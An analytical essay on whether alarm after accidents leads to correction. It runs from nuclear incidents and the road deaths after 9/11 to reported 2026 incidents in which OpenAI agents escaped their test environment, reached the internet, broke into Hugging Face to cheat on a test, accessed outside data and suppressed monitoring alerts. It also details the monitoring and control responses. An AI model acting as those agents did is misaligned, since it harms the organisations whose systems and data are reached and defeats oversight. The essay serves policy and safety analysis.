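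A similar but less alarming accident preceded the one at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They realised in time, and the reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that the same mistake could be much worse elsewhere, but his warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake 18 months later. The industry changed its training and procedures only after the Three Mile Island accident, which frightened the public but also ruined an expensive reactor, so fear wasn't the only reason to change.

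Kasperson and colleagues see this kind of public reaction as a corrective, because technical estimates of risk often leave out the wider consequences of an accident. They also describe hazards that get too little attention, such as smoking, radon gas in homes, and driving without a seat belt. Smoking and radon take decades to kill, which fits the idea that people neglect slow harms. But a driver without a seat belt can die instantly, so suddenness isn't enough to cause alarm. Slovic's example of a train crash suggests that novelty matters too.

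Alarm can also draw attention to the wrong part of a problem. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. Kasperson and colleagues report that the agency concentrated on contaminated food and water because the public was worried about them, although it knew that fumes from leaded petrol were another significant source of exposure.

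### What misdirected alarm can cost

The extra road deaths after 11 September 2001 are the standard example of alarm that does harm. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer first estimated them in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004). He compared US road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months in the previous five years, and attributed about 350 extra deaths to people driving instead of flying. In 2006 he extended the comparison to a full year and estimated 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the number of people aboard the four hijacked planes.

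Driving had increased most on rural interstate highways, as one would expect if people were replacing flights with long car journeys. But road deaths also depend on the weather, the economy and how much people would have driven anyway, and a five-year average doesn't allow for any of these.

Later researchers tried to separate these causes. *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) adjusted for factors such as weather and economic conditions, still found 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, and estimated that the total might eventually reach 2,300. *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (Su and colleagues, 2009) found no clear national increase beyond existing trends, but did find more deaths in the Northeast, where more of the fatal crashes involved alcohol or drugs. Su and colleagues suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer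 (2012) compared the states and found that deaths rose more where driving had increased more, which supports the original explanation.

Fear of flying therefore probably did kill people, but the estimate of 1,595 deaths is much less certain than it looks, and stress may explain some of them. The same alarm led airlines to fit stronger cockpit doors, which made hijacking harder. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain and then crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

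### The break-in at Hugging Face

The AI incidents of 2026 are an early test of whether alarm leads to correction. The most serious began when OpenAI gave AI agents a cybersecurity test that included many tasks no model had ever solved. The agents communicated through channels they weren't supposed to have, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in search of answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the correct answers, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

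| Date in 2026 | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Early sign | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| 26 May | Early sign | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 4–8 July | Partial fix | Agents overload an internal server. Staff rebuild it, but agents get back online the same day |
| 11–13 July | Event | Agents break into Hugging Face |
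| 16 July | Disclosure | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Detection | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents, and a day later they make the connection with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | Disclosure | OpenAI announces that its agents were involved |
| 18 August | Pause | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and says that its largest planned run is still on hold |
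| 28 August | Restart | OpenAI restarts the largest run |
| 20 September | New event and pause | Another model reaches the internet during training, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 1 October | Restart | OpenAI resumes that training |

OpenAI's alert came 54 days after an agent first reached the internet, eight days after the break-in began, and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed some of the agent activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the server failure in July didn't know how significant that activity was.

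As at Davis-Besse, the quiet warning led only to a narrow repair. Staff removed the agents' access and rebuilt the server without understanding that the agents had been cooperating. After the break-in, the company stopped whole categories of work and redesigned its safeguards. Alarm probably explains part of the difference, but by then the staff also knew much more about what the agents could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites another reason to slow down, which was early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest danger level for hacking ability.

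### What OpenAI changed

The clearest improvement was in how quickly OpenAI could recognise a problem. It was already monitoring some of its models' reasoning, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

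When OpenAI replayed the July activity, the new monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is a weak test because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitoring. The 20 September incident is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

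OpenAI also stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training and has them use stored copies of web pages instead, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). The same article reports that Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work in what it called a "sprint", according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026).

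Alarm about one incident also helped people find others. OpenAI reviewed its models' earlier activity and began publishing incident reports. In September it disclosed six more incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Later that month it said its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

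In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). During those months, an organisation whose data an agent had accessed could do little to limit the damage, because it didn't know about the access. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

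### Which responses were voluntary

OpenAI decided when to pause, what to pause and when to start again. The August pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The September pause covered more but lasted 11 days. The public did not learn that it had ended until 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

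A temporary pause can still succeed if its purpose is to gain time for repairs. OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its systems, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. But nobody outside the company had to approve the repairs. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

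Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

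As written, the bill would probably not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. It covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began in a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

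Another bill, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make companies submit powerful models for government review before release, but a model that a company only tested internally might never be reviewed. The existing federal arrangement, under a June executive order, is voluntary (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

California may force changes sooner. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, asking a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem every major AI company has identified.

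By early December, the responses stood roughly as follows:

| Response | Who decides | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Wider monitoring, and training without live internet access | OpenAI | In use |
| Public incident reports | OpenAI | Continuing, with another incident disclosed on 18 November |
| Pauses in training | OpenAI | Over |
| AI Kill Switch Act and American AI Security Act | Congress | Not passed |
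| California's lawsuit | A state court | Undecided |

It is too early to conclude that the alarm about AI produced no binding rules, because a law may take years, while companies can change their practices within weeks of an incident. In the November midterm elections, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress, have promised investigations. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody yet knows what form action on AI will take.

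### A trend that sets off no alarm

Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's AI system, Claude, came to write most of the company's code. Anthropic reports that Claude's share of the code merged into its software rose by an average of about five percentage points a month for 15 months, to over 80% in May 2026. There was no accident to investigate and no obvious day on which to stop and decide whether the change should continue.

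People can still decide what software to build and may check the code carefully, so the trend isn't a harm like the break-in. But it could speed up AI research and leave fewer people able to find mistakes without AI's help. If either effect became dangerous, someone would need to notice and respond.

Few of the existing or proposed rules would make anyone do so. The Kill Switch Act applies after incidents, and the American AI Security Act applies when a company releases a model. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development if continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". But OpenAI decides what is unacceptable, and the promise doesn't limit how much of its work AI may do.

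The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, set a critical threshold for AI that improves itself. A model would reach it if, for example, it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would then halt development until it had adequate safeguards. But AI could write all of a company's code without reaching the threshold if a shortage of computing power still slowed research. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. That threshold doesn't measure how much code AI writes either.

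A rule could respond to the trend directly. For example, once AI wrote half of a company's merged code, the company might have to show outside auditors every year that its staff could still find errors planted in the code. The threshold of half is arbitrary, but it would set a date for the checks to begin. Anthropic would have passed that threshold by May 2026.

Slow changes can still cause political alarm. Companies have been building data centres for years, and the exit poll suggests that many voters now care about them. But the poll covered AI and data centres together, so it doesn't show how much of the concern came from the gradual construction and how much from incidents like the break-in.

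### The debate about warning shots

AI safety researchers were already arguing about warning shots before 2026. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that early writers, especially Yudkowsky and Bostrom, often expected no useful ones, because they thought AI would go quickly from seeming safe to being out of control. The post argues that this is less likely now, partly because AI systems have turned out to be very good at some things and poor at others. A system that can break into a company but can't hide the break-in gives people something to learn from. The post recommends preparing, particularly for incidents whose meaning is unclear. For example, legislators could write a bill before they need it, and companies could agree on what would make them pause.

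*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) takes the opposite view, based on COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people, yet governments continued to fund research that makes viruses more dangerous. Soares argues that stopping this research should have been much easier than stopping AI development, since few people profit from the research and governments could stop funding it. If governments couldn't do that after a pandemic, he argues, they are unlikely to respond well to an AI incident.

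The comparison has some weaknesses. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic had anything to do with laboratory research, so it was an unclear warning about that research. Governments may also have had little help in responding. One reader told Soares in a reply that they knew of nobody working seriously on building public support for pandemic preparedness. A US executive order did restrict federal funding for such laboratory research in May 2025, but that was about five years after the pandemic began. A similar delay would be much too long if AI were advancing quickly.

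People can also explain a warning away. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that several earlier warnings about AI failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. The author took the first convincing talking computer as a warning, but only because they had already worked out what such a machine would mean.

The break-in at Hugging Face has produced a similar disagreement. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and recommends better monitoring, security and alignment. The computer scientist Stuart Russell counts it among "significant loss of control events", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Bonta rejects the idea of rogue AI and blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Altman has used the incident to defend releasing AI systems in stages, arguing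 that some risks appear only in real use. But the incident is weak support for releasing more systems, because the agents mostly ran on a model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

Each explanation leads to a different remedy, and several could be right at once. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, written before the incidents, suggests that an adequate warning would show an AI system subverting security in a way that only made sense if it was misaligned and trying to escape. The agents at OpenAI subverted security, but they seem to have been trying to cheat on a test, so someone who doubts that AI systems will ever seek power can accept OpenAI's whole account without changing their mind.

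Even people who agree that AI is dangerous may choose a remedy that makes things worse. A government might conclude from the break-in that AI is a powerful weapon and rush to build a better one before its rivals do. Better monitoring could also do harm if it made people confident enough to build systems that could evade it. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report from early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

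### Why so few incidents can't settle it

OpenAI changed its practices after both the July and the September incidents. Even with a third such case, this would be weak evidence that alarm leads to correction. If alarm made no difference and companies fixed the cause of half of all incidents anyway, they would still fix all three one time in eight. The July and September incidents also aren't independent. Both happened at OpenAI, which caught the second quickly because of changes it had made after the first.

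Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have acted in 2026 without the alarm. It might have expanded its monitoring anyway, because of Astra. The repairs may also prevent the failures people have already seen while newer systems find other ways around the repairs. A few months without an incident wouldn't rule that out.

The known incidents are also a biased sample, because an incident becomes known only if somebody detects and reports it. If an agent hid its activity well enough, the incident would cause no alarm and never enter the record. The record would then make AI incidents look easier to detect and correct than they are.

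Bonta counts 80 known incidents, which would be enough for a rough comparison. Researchers could rate how alarming each one seemed at the time, without knowing what the company did next, and then check a year later whether the same failure had happened again. If companies had fixed the alarming failures more often than equally serious ones that alarmed nobody, that would be much better evidence that fear leads to correction than the break-in at Hugging Face alone.
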